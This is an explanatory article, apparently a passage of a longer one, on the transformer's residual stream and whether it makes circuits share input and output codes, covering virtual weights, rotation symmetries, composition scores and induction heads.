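# The residual stream and whether it makes a transformer's circuits share input and output types

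## What is the residual stream, and why does everything in a transformer pass through it?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 for machine translation. A transformer language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position produces a probability for every possible next token. Between input and output, it has a stack of layers with the same structure but different weights, which are the numbers set by training. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

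For each token, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The vector's value at a given depth is also called the hidden state, and many papers call it the embedding. Later work takes much of its vocabulary from the Anthropic paper *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In it, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues preferred "residual stream", partly because they believed that the vector often holds information about tokens other than its own.

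A transformer layer is unusual because it adds its output to the vector it receives, so a layer that contributes nothing leaves the vector unchanged. In a classical feed-forward network, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), each layer replaces the representation it receives, so any information the layer doesn't pass on is lost.

### One token on its way through

Take the text "The capital of France is" and follow the last token, "is".

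The model starts by looking up "is" in the embedding, a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-3's table has about 50,000 vectors of 12,288 numbers each, according to Made of Bugs' *Transformers for software engineers*. The vector for "is" is the same in every text and contains nothing about France.

Anything about France has to arrive through attention, the first half of a layer. The attention part consists of heads that run side by side (96 per layer in GPT-3), and each head has four matrices of its own. The query matrix $W_Q$ compresses the stream at "is" to 128 numbers. The key matrix $W_K$ does the same to the stream at every position up to and including "is". The head then takes the dot product of the query with each key (multiply the numbers pairwise and add up), and after a fixed rescaling a function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that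 sum to one. With these weights the head averages another set of short vectors, which the value matrix $W_V$ extracts from the same streams. The output matrix $W_O$ expands the average to 12,288 numbers, and the model adds the result to the stream at "is". If $x_j$ stands for the stream at position $j$, and $A_{ij}$ for the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the head's update at position $i$ is

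$$W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j .$$

Textbooks usually describe attention as stacking the outputs of all heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own slice of the matrix and summing the products. Each head can therefore be treated as adding to the residual stream separately.

The other half of the layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. Its input matrix has one row per neuron, and each layer of GPT-3 has four times as many neurons as there are numbers in the stream. A neuron takes the dot product of its row with the stream, which by now includes whatever the heads have added. It then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result scales the neuron's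 column of the output matrix, and the sum of all the scaled columns is the MLP's update. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) follows earlier work in interpreting each neuron's input weights as a pattern detector and its output weights as what the layer adds when the pattern appears.

The unembedding follows the last layer and also holds one vector per vocabulary token. Each token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its vector with the final residual stream. Another softmax then turns the 50,000 logits into probabilities.

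The model's components are its attention heads and MLPs. A component reads from the stream by multiplying it by an input matrix (a head has three: $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$). It writes by multiplying its result by an output matrix and adding the product to the stream.

### The stream as a running sum

Since layers only ever add, the stream at any depth is the embedding plus every update so far. Let $x_0$ be the embedding, $a_k$ the update from the attention heads of layer $k$, and $m_k$ the update from its MLP. Then

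$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k),$$

an equation that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, obtain by unrolling the layers one by one.

A stream of three numbers and a single layer are enough to see it work. Suppose the embedding is (1, 0, 2) and attention adds (0, 3, 0), so that the stream becomes (1, 3, 2). Let the MLP have just one neuron, which reads with (0, 1, −1) and writes with (2, 0, −2). Its dot product with the stream is 3 − 2 = 1, ReLU leaves that at 1, and the MLP adds (2, 0, −2):

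$$(1, 0, 2) + (0, 3, 0) + (2, 0, -2) = (3, 3, 0).$$

If a vocabulary token has the unembedding vector (1, 1, 0), its logit is 3 + 3 = 6, of which the embedding contributes 1, attention 3 and the MLP 2. Ferrando and colleagues write out this split for a full model, down to individual attention heads, and researchers use it to find which components raised or lowered a token's logit.

The updates add up, but later ones depend on earlier ones. Without attention's (0, 3, 0), the neuron's dot product would have been −2, ReLU would have returned zero, and the MLP would have written nothing. So the sum shows what each component contributed on this input, but not what the stream would have been if one of them had been absent. Finding that out requires removing the component and running the model again.

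### Layer normalisation

The account so far leaves out a step. Before a component in a modern model reads the stream, layer normalisation brings the vector to a standard scale, which keeps training stable. For a vector $z$ it computes

$$\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in $z$, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned factor and offset for each number. Some models, such as Llama 2, use a variant called RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean. The component receives a normalised copy of the stream, so normalisation doesn't change the running sum. The earliest transformers instead normalised the stream itself after each block, so every block rescaled it.

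Most of this is compatible with the linear picture. Elhage and colleagues observe that subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation and that $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are fixed too, so one can multiply all of them into the matrix that follows. The division by $\sigma$ remains, and $\sigma$ depends on the whole stream. It scales all contributions by the same factor at any one reading point, but the factor differs between points, which makes it hard to compare contributions that have gone through different layers.

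Heimersheim and Turner (2023), as reported by Ferrando and colleagues, found that the length of the stream vector grows exponentially over the layers in several models. An early update that is left unchanged keeps its absolute size, but after normalisation it usually makes up a smaller and smaller share of what later components read.

### Circuits and the channel between them

Much interpretability research, which tries to work out how a network computes its outputs, looks for circuits. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the model's computational graph in which the nodes are components, or the features they represent, and the edges are flows of information between them. In the induction circuit, for example, an attention head in an early layer writes into each token's stream which token came before it. A head in a later layer uses that record to find the token that followed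 an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the probability that the same token comes next.

Those two heads are not directly connected, so the early head's record has to stay in the stream until the later head reads it. An early MLP can likewise reach a later one only through the stream. Elhage and colleagues call the stream a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it. A component can use only part of the channel's width. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that layers wrote features into small subspaces that later layers read. How well a writer's output matrix matches a reader's input matrix (their product is known as virtual weights) is a separate question.

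A vector written to the stream stays there until a component adds its negative, because the architecture has no erase operation. In the three-number example, the embedding put a 2 in the third place and the MLP removed it by adding −2. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that trained models do the same. Some neurons write in nearly the opposite direction to the one they read, and some heads attend mostly to the present token and write back a negative version of what they read. They call this "memory management" and leave open whether such components always delete or do so only under certain conditions. The evidence is firmer for a small transformer. According to Ferrando and colleagues, Dao and colleagues (2023) convincingly showed that several of its heads remove what a first-layer head wrote.

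### Where the skip connection came from

The idea behind the residual stream is older than the transformer. The long short-term memory (LSTM), a network from the 1990s that processes a sequence one step at a time, has an internal state that each step adds to, so information can survive over many steps. Highway networks, from 2015, applied the idea across layers instead of time steps. They let a layer's input bypass the layer, and learned gates set the mixture of that input and the layer's new output. ResNets, image-recognition networks from the same year, removed the gates and added a block's input to its output. Such a block only has to learn the difference, or "residual", between its input and the desired output, and this change made it practical to train networks of a hundred layers or more. As *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes, the 2017 transformer has a bypass of this kind around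 every attention and MLP block. The residual stream is these bypasses joined end to end.

Credit for residual connections is disputed. Elhage and colleagues trace the construction to the group of Jürgen Schmidhuber, co-author of both the LSTM and the highway network. *Who invented deep residual learning?* (Schmidhuber, 2025) identifies a paper on residual connections as the most cited scientific article of the 21st century and gives Schmidhuber's own timeline, though he has a stake in the dispute. The transformer also differs from these earlier networks in a way that matters for circuits. ResNets apply nonlinear functions to the stream, or whenever a block accesses it, whereas the only operation a transformer performs on the stream itself is addition.

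### What the arrangement fixes in advance

Even before training, every component must take in and output vectors of the same length, because the model could not add them otherwise. A GPT-3 head works internally with 128 numbers and an MLP with 49,152, but both must output vectors of length 12,288. In its code, Made of Bugs defines the vectors for reading and updating the stream with the same physical type as the stream itself.

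The other constraint is that within a forward pass, a single run from embedding to unembedding, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Heads in the same layer can't feed each other, since they all read the stream before any of them writes to it, though that layer's MLP can read what they wrote. Attention can't get around this, because a head in layer 10 reads the streams of earlier tokens as they stood after layer 9, so nothing layer 20 wrote at those tokens can reach it. In ordinary text generation, results from late layers reach the early layers only through the token the model picks, which becomes input to the next pass.

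Each token has its own residual stream. An MLP reads from and writes to the stream at a single position, and only attention carries information between positions. But an attention head reads that information from the stream at one position and writes it to the stream at another, so information moving between tokens still passes through the stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) accordingly treats the stream in a standard model as the only channel between components, across positions as well as layers. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) also notes that heads can recover information many layers after a component wrote it at another token.

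Position is a partial exception. The original transformer added position signals to the embedding, and so to the stream. In the rotary method, which is now common, each head instead rotates its queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so word order affects the attention weights without first being in the stream.

Hyper-connections replace the single stream with several parallel streams for each token, and *GHC* (2026) reports that several new large language models have adopted a simplified version. In the variant that *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) examines, each layer still reads one vector, because learned weights combine the streams before the layer and spread its output over them afterwards. The general form of hyper-connections also mixes the streams at every layer, which alters the contributions of earlier layers, so a stream is no longer a simple running sum. The simplified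 version drops that mixing, and each of its streams is again a running sum, with a learned weight on every update.

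## In what sense could the residual stream force circuits to share types?

In programming, a type determines what kind of value a variable can hold and which operations accept it. One function's output can be passed to another only if its type matches the second function's input type, so a function that returns a date can't pass its result to one that expects a list of names. In many languages, the compiler rejects such a mismatch before the program runs.

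Chris Olah applied this idea to neural networks in a 2015 essay, *Neural Networks, Types, and Functional Programming*, six years before he co-wrote the Anthropic paper on transformer circuits. He treats a learned representation, the way a vector encodes information, as a type. Two layers work together only if the first produces a representation the second can use, and training adjusts them to match. In a simple chain this is easy to satisfy, since each layer has only one predecessor to match. It becomes a real constraint when several layers write to or read from one representation, and in a transformer every component reads from and writes to the same vector.

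The code in Made of Bugs gives the vectors for reading and updating the stream the same type, so a compiler would accept either in place of the other. It would also accept any attention head in place of any other. The post describes the stream as an "opaque data structure". A component can only take a dot product with some direction or add a vector to the stream; it can't look up a named field. A compiler wouldn't check whether the dot product returns anything useful, which depends on what earlier components wrote along that direction.

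### Three senses of "same type"

Suppose one program stores a temperature in Celsius, as 20.0, and another stores the same temperature in Fahrenheit, as 68.0. Both values are floating-point numbers, so a function written for Celsius will accept 68.0 and return a wrong result. Two functions can also both use Celsius but compute different things, for example if one corrects a sensor's error and the other calculates wind chill.

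The same distinctions apply to a transformer. Two components have the *same shape* if their inputs and outputs are vectors of equal length. All components of a standard transformer meet this condition, but it doesn't determine what the vectors mean. Suppose one head marks a plural subject by adding a vector $u$ to the stream, and another head, twenty layers later, marks a plural subject by adding an unrelated vector $v$. A neuron that reads along $u$ responds to the first head but not the second.

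Components have the *same code* if a given piece of information lies along the same directions wherever it appears. Suppose both heads write $u$ to mark a plural subject, and a neuron reads along $u$ and writes $-u$ after the verb, when the mark is no longer needed. All three components use the same code for plural subjects, even though the neuron removes what the heads wrote.

Two components have the *same role* if they would add the same update to any given stream. This requires them to share a code too, at least for everything they read and write. A shared code can be partial. For example, a model might mark plural subjects the same way at every depth but mark quotations in three different ways.

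Codes can differ in format as well as direction. Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), a compiler that turns short human-readable programs into transformer weights, stores each variable in one of two formats. The categorical format reserves a dimension for every possible value and sets one of them to 1, so if the possible values are 0 to 4, the number 3 becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). The numerical format stores the variable as a single number along one dimension. Tracr's attention heads accept only categorical inputs. The programmer has to declare which format each variable uses, but a trained transformer has no such declarations.

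### Why training might favour one code

The case for a shared code starts with the fact that an update stays in the residual stream until another one cancels it, so many later components can read it. The input matrices are fixed after training, so a neuron that reads along $u$ does so in every text. If plural subjects produced $u$ in half of all sentences and $v$ in the rest, the neuron would miss half of those subjects. Using the same direction every time avoids this, and that direction works for every later component that uses the information.

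Training also makes it easier to reuse an existing code than to replace it. Suppose one head already sends information to a neuron along $u$, and a second head could usefully send the neuron the same information. A weight update that makes the second head write along $u$ changes the neuron's activation immediately, whereas one that makes it write along a new direction has no effect on the neuron until the neuron's input weights change too. Because training proceeds in small steps, it more easily leads the second head to use $u$.

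A more general argument applies to any network with specialised modules, not just transformers. The modules have to exchange messages, and a given message must always trigger the same response in the module that receives it. Arbitrary numbering would work for a handful of possible messages, but for millions it is more efficient to build each message from parts with fixed meanings, such as one part for a verb's tense and another for its subject. The messages then share a consistent data format.

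If networks contain such formats, they are good targets for interpretability. A researcher who works out a format can read every message in it, rather than having to work out each feature separately. Edits should also be more predictable. Changing a model's weights often has side effects, but a channel that exists to carry information between two modules should have few other uses that an edit could disturb.

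The argument allows for an important exception. A model might contain a store of knowledge about the world and many separate heuristics that different contexts trigger. Every heuristic would have to draw on the store, but the model could learn a different way for each one to do so. The heuristics' inputs would then lack a consistent format even though the store had one. The argument also gives no reason for the heuristics to resemble each other internally, so even if it is right about codes, it doesn't extend to roles.

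This is reasoning about what training should favour, and no experiment supports it. It also has a gap, because a reader can accept more than one code. Let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular vectors of length one. A neuron that reads along $u + v$ gets the same value $s$ from an update $s\,u$ as from an update $s\,v$, but unrelated updates can then interfere along either direction. So the pressure towards a single code should be strong for information with many writers and readers, and weak for information that passes between two components, where any free direction would do.

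### What the skip connection does fix

The skip connection, which carries the stream past each block, constrains the model more firmly. This constraint becomes apparent when one tries to change a trained network's coordinates without changing its behaviour.

Consider first a plain stack without skip connections, in which block $k$ replaces the vector it receives:

$$x_k = F_k(x_{k-1}), \qquad F_k(x) = W^{\text{out}}_k\, \sigma\!\left(W^{\text{in}}_k\, x\right).$$

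Here $\sigma$ is whatever nonlinear step the block performs between its two matrices. Let $Q_k$ be any orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) on the space containing $x_k$. Its transpose $Q_k^\top$ undoes it. If we replace $W^{\text{out}}_k$ with $Q_k W^{\text{out}}_k$, the block outputs a rotated or reflected vector. If we also replace the next block's input matrix $W^{\text{in}}_{k+1}$ with $W^{\text{in}}_{k+1} Q_k^\top$, that block undoes the change before using the vector, and the network computes exactly what it did before. We can do this after every block, with a different orthogonal matrix each time.

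In a plain stack, it is therefore meaningless to say that blocks 3 and 7 write a feature in the same direction. Rotating block 7's output and undoing the rotation in block 8 gives an equivalent network in which the two directions differ.

With skip connections the update rule becomes

$$x_k = x_{k-1} + F_k(x_{k-1}),$$

and the first term reaches the next block without passing through any matrix that could turn it. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) goes through a single block. Let $\tilde{x} = Qx$ be the rotated stream, and give the block the matrices $W^{\text{in}} Q^\top$ and $Q W^{\text{out}}$. Its update is then

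$$Q W^{\text{out}} \sigma\!\left(W^{\text{in}} Q^\top Q\, x\right) = Q\,F(x),$$

and the new stream is $Qx + Q F(x) = Q\,(x + F(x))$, the old result in rotated form. This works because the update and the stream have turned by the same $Q$. The next block receives a stream rotated by $Q$ and has to use $Q$ as well, and so on to the end. *ARO* (2026) states the condition for a whole model: the embedding, all layers and the unembedding must share one rotation.

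The three-number example from the previous section shows both the success and the failure. Rotating the first two coordinates by a quarter-circle turns $(a, b, c)$ into $(-b, a, c)$. The embedding (1, 0, 2) becomes (0, 1, 2), and the attention update (0, 3, 0) becomes (−3, 0, 0), which gives a stream of (−3, 1, 2). The neuron's input vector (0, 1, −1) becomes (−1, 0, −1), and its dot product with the stream is 3 − 2 = 1, as before. The neuron adds its rotated output (0, 2, −2), and the final stream is (−3, 3, 0). The unembedding vector becomes (−1, 1, 0), and the logit is 3 + 3 = 6, also unchanged.

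If we rotate only the neuron's output and the unembedding, as we could in a plain stack, the embedding and the attention update stay unrotated. The final stream is then (1, 3, 2) + (0, 2, −2) = (1, 5, 0). The logit becomes 4 because the unembedding reads the whole stream in rotated coordinates, but the part that bypassed the MLP is still in the original ones.

In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove the result for full transformers, including attention and normalisation, and use it to shrink trained models. They rotate the stream so that its least important directions line up with particular coordinates, then delete those coordinates. They first planned to use one rotation throughout, but found that the signals at different blocks "were not aligned", so each block needed its own rotation. This required an extra matrix, $Q_k Q_{k-1}^\top$, in every skip connection.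 They couldn't fold this matrix into the existing weights, so it added to the model's computation.

After they cut the stream's width by a quarter, OPT 66B, a language model from Meta, kept 99% of its average score on five standard tasks. But the misalignment they found concerns the directions in which the stream varies most. These directions can shift from block to block because each block adds something new, even when everything written earlier stays where it was, so the finding doesn't show that any feature changed its direction.

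The inside of a block is much less constrained than the stream. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) sort a transformer's parts by the changes that leave its output intact. One can reorder the neurons of each MLP independently of every other layer, and reorder the heads within a layer, but any rotation of the stream has to be the same throughout the model. They used these changes to align independently trained models. For GPT-2 and for image-recognition transformers, they could then move in a straight line from one model's weights to the other's with little or no loss in performance along the way. Separately trained models thus end up in different coordinates even where they perform similar computations, so a direction that marks plural subjects in one model need not mark them in another.

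Within a single model, however, the skip connections let us meaningfully compare directions across depth. A rotation preserves the angle between any two vectors, so if layers 3 and 20 write the same feature in perpendicular directions, they do so in every rotated version of the model. Whether two layers use the same direction for a feature therefore has a definite answer, which training determines rather than the architecture.

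Normalisation restricts which matrices can serve as $Q$. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which examines what an attacker can recover from a model through its public interface, allows any invertible matrix if the model has no normalisation. Such a matrix may stretch the stream and change the angles between its vectors, provided that every component that reads the stream undoes the change. RMSNorm divides the stream by its length, up to a fixed factor, so only matrices that preserve length remain, which are rotations and reflections. Classical layer normalisation also subtracts the mean, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this by moving the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream.

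All rotated versions of a model behave alike, but they can train differently under Adam, the usual training algorithm. Adam adjusts its step size for each weight separately, so its updates depend on the axes used to write the weights. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) isolates this effect in a small matrix-fitting task by starting from the same point in rotated coordinates. Plain gradient descent arrived at the same fitted matrix apart from rounding error, while Adam's result changed by about a third of the matrix's size. The transformer architecture has no special axes, but transformers develop them in practice, which *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) attributes to Adam. Even with special axes, two layers don't have to put the same feature on the same axis.

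### Common coordinates without a common code

A small network is enough to separate the two. Its stream has five numbers, and the input is a positive number $s$ in the first place. Each of its three layers is a single neuron:

| Layer | Reads from | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | place 1 | the value to places 2 and 3 |
| 2 | place 2 | twice the value to place 4 |
| 3 | place 3 | three times the value to place 5 |

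For $s = 2$ the stream develops as follows:

$$(2,0,0,0,0) \to (2,2,2,0,0) \to (2,2,2,4,0) \to (2,2,2,4,6).$$

All layers use the same vector, and only a rotation of the whole stream would leave the network unchanged. Yet layers 2 and 3 read $s$ from different directions. Layer 1 writes a separate copy of $s$ for each of them, and the skip connections carry both copies without conflict. Erasing the copy in place 2, which layer 2 reads, would not affect layer 3.

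A code can also change partway through the network. For example, in a stream of two numbers, a neuron might read along (1, 0) and write (−1, 1). If the stream is (3, 0), the neuron's value is 3, so it adds (−3, 3) and the stream becomes (0, 3). A component before this neuron has to read the feature from the first coordinate, and a component after it has to read the feature from the second.

A rewrite of this kind takes one neuron per feature, or two if the feature can also take negative values. Leaving normalisation aside, one MLP could even rewrite the entire stream, which in GPT-3 would take 24,576 neurons, half of what each MLP has. The rotation argument doesn't rule this out, because it concerns changes of coordinates that existing weights can absorb, whereas a rewrite is a computation that uses part of a layer's capacity. The skip connection preserves a code without using any of that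 capacity, which is a reason to expect some continuity but doesn't guarantee it.

The Tracr compiler gives each variable its own subspace of the residual stream, perpendicular to all the others, throughout the network. Lindner and colleagues use it to compile a program that computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far were the letter "x". The resulting model's stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the embedding, and one of those marks whether the token is "x". The first MLP writes practically the same information into a thirteenth dimension, perpendicular to the first 12, and the attention head that computes the fraction reads only from that dimension.

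*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes another hand-built system that reserves a subspace for each variable, and points out that both systems require every value a variable could take to be specified in advance. Nobody builds a language model that way, but training can also find working circuits when modules never write to the same place. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers under a similar rule, in which each module writes to its own address and training chooses which addresses each head reads. On a small task in which digits follow letters, two heads learned an induction circuit, with the second head reading the first head's output from its address. The experimenters imposed the separate addresses, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would produce them.

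Separate addresses also require many dimensions. In the basic version of Friedman and colleagues' design, the stream needs $(2 + LH)\,k$ dimensions for $L$ layers of $H$ heads each, where $k$ is the number of values a variable can take. Even if every variable had only two values, a model with GPT-3's 9,216 heads would need 18,436 dimensions, more than the 12,288 GPT-3 has.

GPT-3's residual stream has room for a private channel between every pair of layers, but each channel would be narrow. The model's 96 layers form 4,560 pairs, so each pair could have two perpendicular directions of its own, with some left over. By comparison, a single head can write along 128 directions, and the heads of one layer could together fill the stream. Elhage and colleagues still expect that heads can easily write to separate subspaces and not interact, because each head needs so little of the stream. Directions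 that are only nearly perpendicular would make room for more channels, but the channels would interfere somewhat. Using such directions to store more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

A shortage of dimensions might push a model to use shared directions for the same information. Lindner and colleagues compressed their 14-dimensional model by training a single projection into a smaller space and leaving all other weights unchanged. In eight dimensions, the two markers for "x" shared part of the space instead of having separate directions, which the researchers attributed to their similar content. This result fits the idea, but the method used the same projection at every layer, so the compressed model could not develop different codes at different depths.

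In a second compressed model, which sorts numbers, the encoding itself changed. The original stored each token's target position in the categorical format, but the compressed version stored it in a single dimension, apparently as a plain number. As a result, although the compressed version sorted almost perfectly, its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would mean that the vectors point the same way. The task and the layers' own weights were the same in both models and were compatible with either format. Sorting required the component that wrote the position and the one that read it to use the same format.

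### What each sense predicts

Researchers test these ideas on trained models by swapping two layers or by replacing one layer with a copy of another. They also find a feature's direction at one depth and check whether it works at another.

Components need only share a shape for any such rearrangement to run. GPT-3's 96 layers, placed in any order, would still return a probability for every token, and so would 96 layers of random weights. Testing whether the components share more than a shape requires comparing the altered model's predictions with the original's.

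If layers share a common code, a detector for plural subjects fitted to the stream after layer 10 should still work after layer 40, unless a layer in between has erased that information. A single layer moved later in the network should also still find its inputs in the directions it was trained to read, but one moved earlier will lack whatever the layers that used to come before it would have written. If the code instead drifts with depth, even a layer moved later should misread its inputs, and the damage should grow with the distance moved.

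The strictest predictions come from a shared role. If two layers compute the same function, swapping them or replacing one with a copy of the other changes nothing. A harmful replacement is therefore evidence against a shared role, but a harmless swap is only weak evidence for one. In the five-number network, layers 2 and 3 read $s$ from different places and do different things with it. Swapping them still leaves the stream at (2, 2, 2, 4, 6), because neither reads what the other writes, but replacing layer 3 with a copy of layer 2 changes the result to (2, 2, 2, 8, 0).

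## What decides whether one circuit can feed another?

A component can use an earlier component's output only if it reads along the directions in which the earlier one writes. Because the residual stream is a sum, we can separate one writer's contribution from everything else a later component reads. Suppose the writer computes internal values $h$ and adds $W_{\text{out}}h$ to the stream, and the reader multiplies the stream $x$ by its input matrix $W_{\text{in}}$. Leaving normalisation aside, the reader receives

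$$W_{\text{in}}\,x = W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}\,h + W_{\text{in}}\,x_{\text{rest}},$$

where $x_{\text{rest}}$ is the rest of the stream. Elhage and colleagues call the product $W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}$ the *virtual weights* between the two components. They work like the weights of a direct connection, however many layers lie in between.

In the three-number example, attention wrote along (0, 1, 0) and the neuron read along (0, 1, −1). Their dot product, the virtual weight, is 1, so attention's write of size 3 added 3 to the neuron's input. If the neuron had read along (1, 0, −1), the virtual weight would have been 0, and attention could have written any amount without changing the neuron's input. Writer and reader therefore need the same code for whatever passes between them, but the rest of the model doesn't have to use it.

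Multiplying the embedding and unembedding matrices also gives virtual weights, one for each pair of vocabulary tokens. Each weight is the amount by which the current token directly raises or lowers the logit of a possible next token, without going through any layer. According to Elhage and colleagues, these weights often reflect common word sequences, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

### Three ways into an attention head

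An MLP reads the stream through one matrix, but an attention head has three, so an earlier head can influence it in three ways. It helps to combine the head's matrices in pairs. Up to rescaling, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ before the softmax is

$$(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

The other two matrices, which produce the head's update, combine into $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. An earlier head (1) can then feed a later head (2) through three products:

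| Type | Product | What it changes in the later head |
|---|---|---|
| Query composition | $W_{QK}^{(2)\top}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}$ | the query at the current position |
| Key composition | $W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}$ | the keys that the query is compared with |
| Value composition | $W_{OV}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}$ | the content that the head moves |

Unlike query and key composition, value composition does not change the attention weights, so the two heads behave like a single "virtual attention head". If both attend to the previous token, for instance, the pair moves information from two tokens back. The number of such pairs grows with the square of the number of layers, so a deep model could in principle use them heavily. Elhage and colleagues found that removing the contributions of all the pairs at once in a two-layer model had only a small effect on the loss (the model's average prediction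 error). They suspect that virtual heads matter more in larger models.

### The composition score

To compare pairs of components, Elhage and colleagues divide the size of the product by the sizes of its factors. For a reader's matrix $R$ and a writer's matrix $W$, the composition score is

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1, and multiplying either matrix by a constant doesn't change it.

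The simplest case is a reader that uses one direction $r$ and a writer that uses one direction $w$, as neurons do. The product is then just the number $r \cdot w$, and the score is the absolute cosine of the angle between the two directions:

$$C = \frac{|r \cdot w|}{\|r\|\,\|w\|} = |\cos\theta|.$$

For a writer with $w = (1, 0)$, three possible readers score as follows:

| Reader $r$ | Angle to $w$ | Score |
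|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0° | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 45° | 0.71 |
| (0, 1) | 90° | 0 |

A reader with $r = (-1, 0)$ also scores 1, although the write lowers its input instead of raising it. So the score measures how well the directions line up, regardless of the sign of the effect or the size of the write.

Attention heads use many directions at once. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, shows that the squared score is then a weighted average of squared cosines:

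$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}.$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the reader's squared weight that falls on its $k$-th input direction, $q_\ell$ is the share of the writer's squared weight that falls on its $\ell$-th output direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between those directions. For a randomly oriented pair, the average of $C^2$ is exactly $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the stream. This corresponds to a score of about 0.036 in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model whose stream has 768 dimensions.

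This averaging makes the scores of whole heads hard to interpret. A head in GPT-2 small can write along 64 directions. If a writer and a reader used the same 64 directions with equal weight, they would score only 1/8, because each direction matches one of the other head's directions and is perpendicular to the remaining 63. If they shared a single direction and the other 63 were random, the score would be about 0.039, which is hardly above chance, so a low score doesn't rule out a narrow but perfectly aligned channel between two heads.

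### An induction head, step by step

The induction circuit introduced earlier works only because one head's keys read what another head wrote. Suppose the tokenizer splits the name "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". The name has appeared once, and the text has now reached "D" again. The model should predict "urs".

When the name first occurred, a first-layer head at "urs" attended to the previous token and added a record of "D" to the stream there. At the second "D", a second-layer head (the induction head) forms its query from "D" and compares it with the keys of all earlier positions. The key at "urs" includes the record of "D", so it matches the query. The head attends to "urs", copies that token's identity, and raises the logit of "urs".

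The attention score shows where the earlier head comes in. Let $i$ be the position of the second "D" and $j$ the position of the first "urs", so that $j-1$ is the first "D". If $x$ stands for the token embeddings and the first head attends only to the previous token, the induction head's score is

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}^{(2)}\left(x_j + W_{OV}^{(1)}x_{j-1}\right),$$

leaving out what the first head added to the query. The first term compares "D" with "urs" and finds no match. The second compares "D" with the token before "urs", which is also "D". That comparison goes through $W_{QK}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)}$, the product for key composition. If the product were zero, the head could find the earlier "D" but not the token that came after it.

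A one-layer model has no earlier head to read from, so it copies more crudely, by raising the probability of earlier tokens in places where they usually fit. An induction head doesn't depend on which tokens usually fit where. Elhage and colleagues tested their two-layer model on a random sequence of tokens, repeated three times, and its induction heads still attended to the right places. Models that add position signals to the stream can also build induction heads by a method other than key composition.

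A high composition score shows that the later head's keys depend on the earlier head's output, but not that they use it to match tokens. To test for matching, Elhage and colleagues wrote the key-composition product as a table of scores between pairs of tokens and computed its eigenvalues. Positive eigenvalues mean that a token tends to match itself. Almost any large product would give a high composition score, but a random one would have as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In the induction heads, the eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive. The corresponding table for the heads' outputs also had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues, as expected of heads that copy.

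### From a two-layer model to GPT-2

That two-layer model had no MLPs. When Elhage and colleagues first computed composition scores for all its pairs of heads, only key composition stood out, and it involved just one first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token. The second-layer heads that read from it were the induction heads. Most other pairs scored well below random matrices of the same shape.

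They later found a bug in the code behind the figure. To save computing time, the code reordered the matrices in each product, which is valid for some quantities but not for the Frobenius norm. As a result, it measured something close to the induction mechanism itself and filtered out other kinds of composition. In the corrected figure, the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is more composition overall. Two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The statement that most pairs fell below the random baseline comes from the original figure, so it is weak evidence even for this one model.

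In GPT-2 small the plain score was less informative, because pairs of heads already known to interact didn't score reliably higher than random heads. *Talking Heads* took these pairs from a circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced in 2022. In the circuit's task, John and Mary go to a shop, John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to complete the sentence with "Mary". A duplicate-token head detects that "John" has occurred twice. It feeds several inhibition heads, which in turn feed a mover head and steer its attention away from "John". The mover head copies a name to the output.

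The researchers therefore split each head's matrix by singular value decomposition,

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{i} s_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

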